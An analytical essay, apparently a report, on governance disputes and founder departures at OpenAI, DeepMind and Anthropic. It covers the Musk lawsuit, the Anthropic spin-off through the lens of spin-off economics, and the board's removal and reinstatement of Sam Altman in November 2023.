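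OpenAI replies that these notes were about whether to accept Musk's October conditions, that nobody told him they had accepted, and that he himself had wanted a for-profit. The emails and the company he registered leave little doubt about the last point. But agreeing in 2017 to a for-profit that he would control does not commit him to one that other people created later. OpenAI's lawyers had a stronger case in arguing that his donations came without conditions. Sutskever testified that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a non-profit, and Brockman denied making such a promise.

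Testimony also added details missing from the emails. Brockman described an August 2017 meeting at which the others refused Musk's terms and Musk stood up and stormed around the table. "I actually thought he was going to hit me," he told the jury, according to The Nightly's *OpenAI executive Greg Brockman tells jury he feared Elon Musk*. Other testimony matched the record less closely. Altman praised OpenAI's team spirit and presented himself as having stood up for Brockman and Sutskever, but he did not mention that he had needed ten days in September 2017 to decide whether he could trust them. Brockman said Musk's quarterly donations ended in 2018, but according to OpenAI's March 2024 post, Musk withheld money in the middle of the 2017 talks and the investor Reid Hoffman covered salaries.

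On 18 May the nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed the case. For the claims to be timely, the harm had to occur after August 2021 for the first, August 2022 for the second and November 2021 for the third, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* recounts Musk's argument that he understood the full extent of the change only in 2023. An exchange in March 2019 probably weakened that argument. Altman sent Musk a draft of the for-profit announcement, and Musk's only recorded request was for OpenAI to make clear that he had no financial interest in it.

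The jury did not decide whether anyone had betrayed the charity, so the verdict does not settle whose account of 2017 is right. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The appeal already before that court in the summer came from a separate case, xAI's trade-secrets suit against OpenAI.

### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

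The September message had named Hassabis as someone who might create an AGI dictatorship. Meanwhile, he and his co-founders were trying to keep any single company from controlling their technology. Before Google completed its purchase of DeepMind in 2014, the two companies signed an agreement giving an ethics board control of any future AGI, according to a 2019 report in *1843*, The Economist's sister magazine.

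The founders then spent years seeking something stronger, as Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal in May 2021. At a staff retreat in Scotland in 2017, DeepMind's leaders said they planned to separate from Google and become a "global interest company", a name with no legal meaning. In later talks they proposed a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form without shareholders that charities often use. Alphabet, Google's parent company, would keep paying for the research and get an exclusive licence to the results, but would not be allowed to use them for weapons or surveillance. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff the talks were over and DeepMind would remain part of Alphabet.

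Neither company published Google's reasons, but they are easy to guess. In 2019 DeepMind lost £477 million and earned nearly all its revenue from other parts of Alphabet, and its parent wrote off £1.1 billion that it owed. Google would have kept funding DeepMind while giving up final control of technology it already owned.

DeepMind's founders stayed. Leaving would have meant starting again without DeepMind's research, staff or computers, because Google owned the research and computers and employed the staff. Lack of outside money is a weaker explanation, because Anthropic's founders had just left OpenAI and were raising funds at about the same time. DeepMind's founders also had less to fight over among themselves, because Google had final control and so none of them had to accept another founder's final authority. Suleyman's earlier move to Google followed complaints about how he managed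 staff rather than any known dispute over independence. Hassabis gained from staying, since Google put him in charge of its combined AI research in 2023.

The OpenAI and DeepMind groups both thought AGI was too important for any one party to control, but only the OpenAI group broke up over the issue. Nobody owned OpenAI, which was a non-profit, so Musk could not impose his terms, and the others could keep the organisation when he left. Google owned DeepMind and could refuse to give up control.

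## Disagreement over purpose and the founding of rival companies

After Musk left, the people who stayed at OpenAI still disagreed about what its mission required. The largest group to leave over that question founded Anthropic. None of Anthropic's seven co-founders was on OpenAI's founding list, so OpenAI's low founder departure rate after 2018 does not reflect the most important split in its history.

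### The group around Dario Amodei

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI from Google in 2016 and became vice-president of research. In 2017 he wrote a 26-page internal paper, "Big Blob of Compute", arguing that machine intelligence depends mainly on scale. His group went on to build GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. They also worked out scaling laws, formulas for how much a model improves as its size, data and computing power grow.

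Most of the other founders had worked on the same projects. Tom Brown was lead author of the GPT-3 paper. Jared Kaplan, a physicist, was a research consultant to OpenAI and developed the scaling laws with Dario Amodei, according to Expansión. Sam McCandlish, also a physicist, worked on them as well. Christopher Olah studied the inner workings of neural networks, Jack Clark ran policy, and Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister, managed technical teams. They were already a working group when they left, which made it easier to start a new company and gave each of them colleagues to leave with.

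OpenAI announced the departure in friendly terms on 29 December 2020, saying the group's new project would probably focus less on products and more on research. Mint's *'Why argue with someone you don't trust?'* reports that the two Amodeis and nine other employees left to establish Anthropic.

Dario Amodei has explained the departure himself, though mostly years later and as the head of a competitor. Much of the detail comes from the journalist Kevin Roose, who interviewed more than 150 people for an account that The Atlantic published in September 2026. 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事* and 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026) summarise Roose's account in Chinese.

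### From a fundraising plan to a "divorce"

The trouble began in 2017, when Musk was withdrawing and OpenAI needed money. Five people familiar with the matter told Roose that Brockman and Sutskever had devised a "Countries Plan", under which governments would bid for rights to OpenAI's future AGI. According to 龙, they reasoned that governments would eventually take AGI from any private company, so OpenAI might as well sell it to them early. In December 2017 Amodei told them and other executives by email that the plan would worsen an arms race, might lead to human rights atrocities and would damage OpenAI's moral legitimacy. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Atlantic that the company had briefly considered becoming an international collaboration but had never considered selling AGI to any country. 量子位 writes that the plan began as an alliance of countries sharing benefits and risks and later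 became a competition for access, so the two sides may be describing different stages of the same idea.

The next dispute was about Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI's charter made the unusual promise that if a safety-minded project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help. Amodei thought a merger was the most likely way to keep this promise, so he wanted Microsoft to have no veto over an acquisition of OpenAI. Altman told him that Microsoft had refused to agree to this. Amodei came to believe that Altman had conceded the point, or had never raised it, and then lied to him.

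Smaller incidents added to Amodei's distrust. He asked for the list of customers approved to test GPT-3 and later said he had found a longer one that Altman had not mentioned. Clark had to stop Altman's idea of giving the rapper Kanye West early access.

The safety group was hard to work with too. Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of a long report in The Information, reports that Amodei made much of his team's code and many of its message channels private while OpenAI was still encouraging staff to share research. Before GPT-3's training began, his team also worried that the model might reach AGI. It came nowhere close, but the worry delayed Microsoft's investment for months.

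In 2019 Amodei considered moving to DeepMind. Kaplan suggested that they take everyone who cared about safety and start a company instead. The following year Amodei gave Altman his conditions for staying, including a safety-team veto over new products. He expected Altman to refuse but hoped the demand would force a compromise. Meanwhile the seven set up a private channel called "BATNA", a business-school acronym for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", where they discussed which researchers to take, where to find money and how many chips they needed.

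When the talks failed, they hired lawyers and negotiated what they called the divorce. Under the agreement, they could take some internal research documents and recruit OpenAI staff for a few weeks, but then could not recruit them for a year. Both sides promised not to disparage each other in public. Amodei announced the departures at an all-staff video meeting in December. After Clark typed "I love you all" into the chat, OpenAI removed the seven from the meeting, cut off their email and locked their laptops.

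### Why they left

Dario Amodei has said he left OpenAI over vision and trust. NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Dario Amodei Explains Why He Left Sam Altman's OpenAI* reports a podcast from February 2026 in which he named two convictions, that scale would make models far more capable and that a technology with such large effects had to be built the right way. He said OpenAI's leaders were starting to believe his group about scale and eventually went in that direction, but he was not convinced that they were serious about building the technology the right way. In June, Mint reports, he told Bloomberg that he saw no point in arguing with people whose vision he did not share and whom he did not trust.

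Commercial direction is a weaker explanation than it first appears. 龙 reports that Amodei resented OpenAI's commercial turn, and in 2021 he planned Anthropic as a research lab of about 50 people. But in a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied that the group had left because of the Microsoft deal or because it opposed selling AI. He said that he had helped build and commercialise GPT-3, and that the question had been how to commercialise AI. Anthropic's later growth into a very large business fits that answer better than it fits a principled objection to commerce.

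Later reporting gives more weight to personal grievances and control. Mint's *The decadelong feud shaping the future of AI*, which republished a Wall Street Journal investigation from March 2026, describes lasting resentment and "jockeying" over power and credit. According to eWeek's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry*, Altman assured Amodei that Brockman and Sutskever would have no authority over him, but Amodei later discovered a deal that let both of them fire him. SmarterX relays the Journal's claims that Amodei kept Brockman off the GPT project and that Altman accused Amodei and his sister of plotting against him, though Altman remembers accusing them only of political behaviour.

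These motives are hard to separate because anyone who thinks AGI is dangerous will treat who runs the company as a safety question. A veto over products would have made releases safer, if the safety team judged well, and would also have made Amodei much more powerful. The best evidence of a real disagreement about purpose is his email of December 2017, because he wrote it when he had no rival company to promote. But he was objecting to a plan by Brockman and Sutskever that OpenAI then shelved, and he stayed for three more years. Disagreement about purpose was evidently not enough to make him leave. He probably left only after he also lost trust in OpenAI's leaders, as each incident persuaded him that they would not keep their promises about safety.

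### What ordinary spin-offs look like

Spin-offs, new companies founded by people who left an existing one in the same industry, were common long before AI. *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (Klepper and Thompson, 2009) explained many of them by disagreement among managers.

In their model, managers must choose a strategy *x* that is as close as possible to the best one, *θ*, which nobody knows. The firm is worth

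*A* − (*x* − *θ*)²,

where *A* is its value with a perfect strategy. Each manager gets imperfect evidence about *θ* and forms an estimate. The firm adopts an average of these estimates, weighted by how much influence each manager has. The distance between a manager's own estimate and the firm's strategy is that manager's disagreement, Δ. The manager leaves to start a company as soon as

Δ² ≥ *k*,

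where *k* is the cost of setting one up.

Suppose a dissident thinks the best strategy is 10 and all the other managers think it is 2. If the dissident has a quarter of the influence, the firm chooses 4, so Δ is 6 and Δ² is 36. With half the influence, the firm chooses 6, and Δ² falls to 16. If a new company costs 25, the dissident leaves in the first case and stays in the second, even though nobody's views have changed. Amodei's demand for a veto was a request for more such influence, at least over releases.

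Rational colleagues who honestly share what they know should come to agree, so the model must include a reason why talking does not end the disagreement. Klepper and Thompson assume that one manager has better information and the others cannot tell. The others give everyone's evidence equal weight, while the better-informed manager gives more weight to his or her own. Because the model assumes that the dissident is right on average, it can't be used to argue that Amodei was right. An overconfident manager would leave in much the same way.

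The evidence comes mostly from American industries such as cars, semiconductors, lasers and disk drives. In many innovative industries, spin-offs make up more than 20% of new entrants, and they tend to do better than other new companies. Successful firms produce more spin-offs, and their spin-offs do better. The rate at which a firm produces spin-offs usually rises until it is about 14 years old, and is higher around the time of an acquisition or a change of chief executive. The model reproduces these patterns, but Klepper and Thompson knew about them when they built it, so the match is weaker evidence for the model than a successful prediction would be.

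Fairchild Semiconductor is the best-known precedent. Eight senior employees left Shockley, an early transistor company, in 1957 after a conflict over management and silicon transistors, and founded Fairchild. Fairchild then produced 24 spin-offs. Two groups left in 1961 because its head of research, Gordon Moore, did not see the full potential of integrated circuits. Moore left with Robert Noyce in 1968 to found Intel, frustrated with the parent company and with Fairchild's failure to bring new products to market.

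Klepper and Thompson list the reasons for 13 leading semiconductor spin-offs in Silicon Valley between 1957 and 1986. Strategic disagreement appears in five cases and management conflict in eight, with Fairchild in both groups. The mixture of principle and grievance at OpenAI was therefore fairly normal. But these histories rely partly on the founders' testimony, and founders have good reason to remember a quarrel over stock options or status as a difference of vision.

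Anthropic fits the pattern well. OpenAI was a leader in its field and had recently acquired a new chief executive and a powerful outside funder. The people who left were senior, and investors gave them $124 million within months. California does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining or founding a competitor, which kept *k* low. Thompson and Chen, in *Disagreements, Employee spinoffs and the Choice of Technology*, add that some spin-offs form to continue an old idea that the parent is abandoning. Anthropic's founders saw themselves as keeping to a purpose that OpenAI was giving up.

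### When the technology is dangerous

A researcher who thinks that carelessly built AGI could kill everyone also thinks OpenAI's mistakes could still kill him after he leaves, whereas an engineer who left Fairchild over integrated circuits no longer had to worry about Fairchild's decisions. By leaving, the researcher can avoid taking part and try to build something safer, but he gives up most of his influence over the company he fears. His belief in the danger makes it harder to stay under a leader he distrusts, but it also makes leaving a much less complete remedy than it is in the model.

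Klepper and Thompson deliberately left out the effects of competition between a spin-off and its parent. For a dangerous technology, these effects may matter more than anything else about the split. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that when OpenAI learned at the end of 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, Altman immediately told staff to speed up their own (reported in HotNews.ro's *„Război total”. În culisele luptei pentru putere*). OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. It might have done so soon anyway, but Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might not have come so quickly without the rivalry.

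Amodei hopes that competition can also raise standards. In the June interview he argued that trustworthy companies should get together and leave the untrustworthy ones little choice but to "adopt the same standards". A safer competitor could do this by making good practice normal and attracting staff who care about it. But to have any influence it has to stay near the frontier, which means building technology it considers dangerous almost as fast as its rivals do.

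### Smaller and more uniform groups

The mission helped hold Amodei's group together by giving its members something in common that other colleagues seemed to lack, but it also made them difficult to bargain with. A former colleague told Roose that Amodei had a habit of announcing that they must do something because it was morally right, and that "because safety" became a way to win any argument. People can split a budget or take turns choosing projects, but they can't easily compromise with someone who says their proposal is immoral. The two sides couldn't agree on how to keep working together, though they did settle who could recruit whom and who could keep which documents after the split.

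A split like this should leave both groups more uniform. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in 1987 that organisations grow more alike because they attract and select people who fit, and people who do not fit leave. OpenAI lost some of the people most likely to object to its leaders' decisions, while Anthropic started with people who had just made the same difficult choice to leave. Nobody measured the range of opinion at either company before and after the split, so this effect is likely but not established.

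Sutskever's public statement on leaving OpenAI gave an incomplete account of his views. He had helped devise the plan that appalled Amodei, but by late 2023 he shared much of Amodei's distrust. He told three directors that he did not think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI", according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*. When he left in May 2024, after the attempt to remove Altman had failed, he wrote publicly that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AGI under its existing leaders. Anyone relying on that message would have classed his departure as ordinary turnover.

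A month later Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence. It planned to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence, a more radical break with OpenAI's strategy than Anthropic's. The founders said this would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. Sutskever has said little in public about why he left OpenAI, so the evidence of a dispute over purpose comes mainly from what he chose to build. He also took far fewer people with him than Anthropic's founders had. Of his two co-founders, only Daniel Levy came from OpenAI, while Daniel Gross was an investor and former Apple executive. Gross left within about a year, even though the team was small and had a single aim.

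### The same dispute inside Anthropic

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they doubted that its leaders took the danger seriously. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 even though he thought its leaders did take the danger seriously. He had worked at the two companies for three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. He had moved to Anthropic earlier that year partly because of its reputation for safety, according to Indulgexpress.

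Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that the departing researcher wrote on X, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards AI that improves itself. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates the full thread, in which he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and so they had to get there first. He thought agreements between American companies to control the pace had become more feasible, and that preventing a global race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

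Coxon's criticism is more credible because he gave up money to make it. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but feared what growing pressure would do. His departure is therefore not evidence of misconduct at Anthropic, and he was too junior and too new for it to count as a split in the leading group.

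Anthropic had no immediate comment, according to Reporter.gr, but a reply from Evan Hubinger drew attention. Hubinger leads the company's alignment science team, which studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, also quotes him as saying that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hubinger was speaking for himself. He agreed with Coxon about the danger and about how unprepared Anthropic was, but he stayed at the company while Coxon left the industry.

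The spin-off model helps to explain why Coxon did not found a rival. A new company is useful to someone who wants to follow a strategy the old one rejected. Coxon wanted the whole industry to slow down, which no single company could bring about, and another competitor would probably have made a slowdown harder.

Many people still at the companies want at least the option of slowing down. On 28 July 2026, employees of competing AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Thinking Machines. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Coxon, Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

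The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in CNN, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). They wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), so CNN's headline overstates the request. Such a modest request could attract people who disagree about whether to slow down now, and OpenAI issued a supportive statement, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The letter shows that people on both sides of the 2020 split are concerned about pace, but signing it required little sacrifice and did not require them to oppose their employers.

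An open letter from earlier in 2026 is better evidence that employees' loyalties can extend beyond their own company. After Anthropic refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then urged their own companies to resist similar pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating for the arrangement Anthropic had turned down, so these employees were siding with a competitor against a deal their employers wanted.

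## The removal and return of Sam Altman in November 2023

The arrangement that followed the 2017 dispute left final authority over OpenAI with the non-profit's board. On 17 November 2023 the directors used that authority to dismiss Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff then threatened to leave. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were off the board. For a long time, outsiders knew about these events mostly from anonymous sources. Several participants have since testified in Musk's lawsuit, although they were recalling events from about two years earlier and most had money or a reputation at stake.

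### A year of waiting

Sutskever said in his deposition on 1 October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*) that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He would not call this planning, because removal had not been feasible. He had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

Sutskever's chance to remove Altman came in 2023, when the investor Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd left the nine-member board for different reasons. The remaining six directors were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three outsiders. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner was a policy researcher at Georgetown University, and Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur. Sutskever and the outsiders now held four of the six votes, a majority they would not have had on the larger board if the three departed directors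 had backed Altman.

The outsiders already had doubts. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, reports that in winter 2022 Altman told the directors that a safety board shared with Microsoft had approved three new features of GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one. She told the court that no single act had led to the dismissal. She had been concerned about Altman's honesty and his "resistance of board oversight" (Fortune, 2026).

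Much of the detail came from Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that in September 2022 she gave Altman a written list of complaints about constant panic and changing priorities. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports her later testimony that Altman had lied to her about the safety requirements for a new model. She said he told her that OpenAI's lawyers had decided the model could skip the company's deployment safety board, when they had not.

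In autumn 2023 one of the outside directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever for evidence. Sutskever sent all three outside directors a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email in case it leaked, and he did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions. He also sent the board a similar memo about Brockman.

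Most or all of the screenshots in the Altman memo came from Murati. Sutskever also wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up programme Altman once ran, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another executive, and he did not check it with Lightcap. He suggested several colleagues the directors might want to interview but could not recall any discussion of interviewing them. At the time, he thought he knew whether Altman supported or opposed sending the safety board the model in Murati's complaint, but he later realised he had not known.

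The accusations may still be true despite these gaps. Murati repeated some of the most serious ones under oath, and Toner had complaints of her own. But the memo depended heavily on Murati, and nobody had made sure she would defend it in public.

The directors also had a reason to hurry, because Toner could have lost her seat. In October she had published a paper that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point supported asking her to leave the board. If an ally of Altman had replaced her, his opponents would have had only three of the six votes. Sutskever himself blamed the rush on the directors' inexperience. At the trial he added that they had received poor legal advice, according to Wired's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

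### From Thursday's signatures to Wednesday's return

On Thursday 16 November the four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They told Murati that evening and told Altman by video call at noon on Friday. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. The directors announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave no examples.

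The directors also removed Brockman from the board. Fortune (2024) describes Altman's dismissal as going against Brockman's will, but Brockman never had a chance to vote on it. He posted that night that he had learned of it after Altman did, and that the directors had told him they wanted him to stay at the company. He resigned within hours, and three senior researchers then resigned too.

Altman's dismissal quickly set the executives against the board. Hagey reported that on Friday night Murati and the other executives gave the directors thirty minutes to explain themselves or resign. In his deposition, Sutskever described a meeting at which the executives said that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be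 right, but he was sure this was not such a case.

That weekend, probably on Saturday, the directors held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic and having Anthropic's leaders run the combined company. Sutskever did not know which side had suggested the merger, but Reuters reported at the time that OpenAI's board had approached Dario Amodei and that he had declined. Sutskever recalled that Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles, and that the talks ended almost at once. He said he was "very unhappy" about the idea and that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. Sutskever is the only source for these details of the talks, and he gave them from memory to a lawyer for OpenAI who had just asked about Toner's links to people close to Anthropic.

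Altman and the directors also discussed his return that weekend, and Murati, as interim chief executive, rehired him. On Sunday night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Field describes 78 text messages that Murati and Altman exchanged between Sunday evening and Monday morning. At about 2:30 a.m. he asked her whether things were going well or badly, and she replied, "Directionally very bad." She also told him that the directors did not care if everyone quit and did not want his "hand on agi".

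OpenAI's staff had the option of moving to Microsoft. Late on Sunday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join the company with colleagues to lead a new AI group. *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (Nadella, 2023) contains the posts from those days. According to The American Bazaar, Microsoft completed the legal work for a new subsidiary within 24 hours, and hiring Altman and those who followed him would have cost an estimated $25 billion, or slightly less. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) gives a figure of up to $29 billion.

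On Monday the staff sent the board a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Murati signed first and Sutskever twelfth. That morning Sutskever said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*).

Signature counts differ because people kept signing. The letter had about 500 signatures when it became public on Monday morning and more than 700 by that evening. Field gives the later total as more than 750. Press reports that week put OpenAI's staff at about 770, so roughly 97% eventually signed.

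Late on Tuesday 21 November, Pacific time, OpenAI announced a settlement. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, would chair a new board whose other members were Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board, and Altman accepted an internal investigation into his conduct (Fortune, 2023).

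Microsoft had a say in who joined the new board. Nadella testified that he and his colleagues discussed 14 candidates. He acknowledged that they vetoed at least two, though he described their input as suggestions. GeekWire reports that Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Microsoft then received a seat as an observer without a vote, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's billions can't buy a voting seat on new OpenAI board*.

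### The lawyers' review

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They concluded that the directors and Altman had lost trust in each other. They also concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to dismiss him. They found that the directors had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen the upheaval, and that they had acted quickly, without a full inquiry, advance warning to the people most affected or a chance for Altman to respond. OpenAI announced at the same time as the summary that Altman would rejoin the board.

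According to the summary, the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Toner and McCauley, however, wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that senior leaders had privately told the board of grave concerns about Altman, and that his conduct had undermined the board's oversight of the company. Both accounts can be true if the directors worried less about a particular product than about whether they could believe what Altman told them about it.

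The review is still weak evidence on whether the accusations were true. OpenAI published only a summary, and the two directors who oversaw the investigation had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. Zilis, who had left the board before the crisis, testified that she was most troubled by the firm's failure to tell the public what had really happened. Sutskever knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's and Summers's independence, but said he had been too removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

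*Altman Fires Back At Musk During OpenAI Trial Testimony* (2026) reports that Altman called his removal "an incredible betrayal" in his testimony. He said he had watched years of his work nearly be destroyed and could have had a much easier and more lucrative life at Microsoft. If so, he gave that up to return, although he also regained control of one of the world's most important AI companies.

### Holding the votes without the company

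The directors kept their formal power throughout. OpenAI's board governed a non-profit, so no shareholders could vote it out. The board had four members once Altman and Brockman were gone. After Sutskever changed sides, the other three still had a majority, so nobody could appoint a new board without them.

However, the directors could not make anyone work for OpenAI or supply it with computers. The winning coalition was much larger than their majority and included people with no vote.

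| Group | What it could withhold | What it stood to lose | When it chose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brockman and the researchers who resigned | Technical leadership, and an example for others to follow | Jobs, shares and influence over the technology | Friday, within hours of the dismissal |
| Murati and the other executives | Daily control of the company and credibility with staff | Their positions and a company they had helped to build | Confronted the board on Friday; Murati had rehired Altman by Sunday |
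| Investors other than Microsoft | Money for the planned share sale and for later funding | Most or all of their investment | Pressed for Altman's return over the weekend |
| Microsoft | Computing power, money and a refuge for staff | Its investment and the source of its main AI products | Supported Murati on Friday; offered jobs late on Sunday |
| Sutskever | The support of a founder and the chief scientist | His life's work, friendships and a large stake | Voted for removal on Thursday; signed the letter by Monday |
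| The wider staff | The skills needed to build and run the models | Jobs, shares and the company itself | Protested online at the weekend; signed mostly on Monday |

Microsoft's offer mattered even though the staff never had to take it up. Suppose a job at OpenAI is worth *V* if everyone stays and *pV* if only a share *p* of the staff stays, and that the best job elsewhere is worth *W*. A person who cares only about this will stay if

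*pV* > *W*,

so the company holds together only while people expect more than *W*/*V* of their colleagues to stay. If the best outside job is worth half as much as the old one, half the staff must stay to make staying worthwhile. If Microsoft raises it to 95%, then 95% must stay. A good enough refuge makes a company so fragile that a rumour of departures can empty it.

Nadella testified that he had offered the jobs because employees were already planning to quit en masse, according to California Insider. If the model is right, the offer also encouraged them to quit. Musk's lawyers accused Microsoft of helping to engineer a coup to take over the board. Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement, and the timing partly supports him, since the executives had confronted the board before he made his offer. But once Microsoft had shown that the staff could leave together, it didn't need to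 make demands.

The offer also weakened Toner's argument about the mission. A director who thought Altman should not control AGI might rather see OpenAI collapse than give it back to him. By Monday, though, a collapse would probably have meant Altman leading most of the same researchers at Microsoft, with no non-profit board above him. The directors could at least use their votes to bargain for three things: an investigation, a board seat for one of them, and Altman's exclusion from the board for the time being. This is probably why they settled, though they had also failed to find a chief executive the staff would accept.

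### Why secrecy left the board alone

The directors had a good reason for secrecy. In a 2024 podcast, Toner said they believed Altman would do everything he could to undermine them if he suspected their plans. He gathered support over a single weekend, which suggests she was right about his abilities.

Telling more people would have quickly raised the risk of a leak. If we assume, for illustration, that each person who knows of a plan has an independent 10% chance of letting it slip, five people have about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of keeping the secret, and twenty have about a 12% chance. The directors therefore could not easily both surprise Altman and persuade the people whose support they would need afterwards.

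By Friday afternoon, the staff knew only that four directors had dismissed a successful chief executive for unspecified dishonesty. Most of them hardly knew three of those directors. On Saturday, Lightcap told them that the cause was a breakdown in communication rather than wrongdoing or anything related to safety or finances. Nadella testified that he never got clarity about the reasons. Bloomberg reported on 21 November that even Shear, the board's own choice, would leave if the directors could not show him written evidence for their decision.

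The directors found the memo hard to use because, Hagey reported, they felt unable to reveal Murati as a source of some of their most detailed evidence. They had counted on her to calm the staff while they searched for a permanent chief executive. Toner testified that Murati told them she would stay on only if they could "legitimize" the decision, and that Murati could have done this herself by telling her team what she had told the board. In Toner's view, Murati was trying to judge how events would turn out without realising that she herself would determine the outcome.

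Murati saw her role differently. She testified that her concerns had been "completely management related" and that the board had not followed a process anyone could trust. She may sincerely have seen a difference between reporting a difficult boss and voting to dismiss him overnight. But Sutskever testified that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time", according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). If he is right, the dismissal surprised her less than she let her staff believe. Either way, she had strong reasons to change sides, because she was suddenly responsible for keeping the company running and would be working for Altman again if he came back.

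Sutskever had misjudged the staff. Hagey wrote that he expected them to cheer, but he corrected this in his deposition, saying he had expected them not to "feel strongly either way". His mistake was understandable, because he had been talking mostly to people with complaints about Altman. When the executives threatened to leave, he faced a choice between Altman's return and outcomes he liked even less, including a merger with Anthropic. Observer reports that he called his support for Altman's reinstatement a "Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt.

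The four directors had agreed on removing Altman but not on what should follow. Sutskever opposed the merger that his colleagues favoured, and he did not share Toner's view of what the mission allowed. Weeks earlier he had been willing to see her leave the board. Until Friday the directors had needed to agree only on Altman's removal, but after that they had to make several decisions a day.

The removal might still have failed if the directors had been more open. Murati already knew much of the evidence, and she joined the revolt. Some employees might have read the memo and decided to keep a difficult chief executive rather than let the company collapse. But staff who shared the directors' doubts had no documented case to rally around.

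### Loyalty, money or fear of collapse

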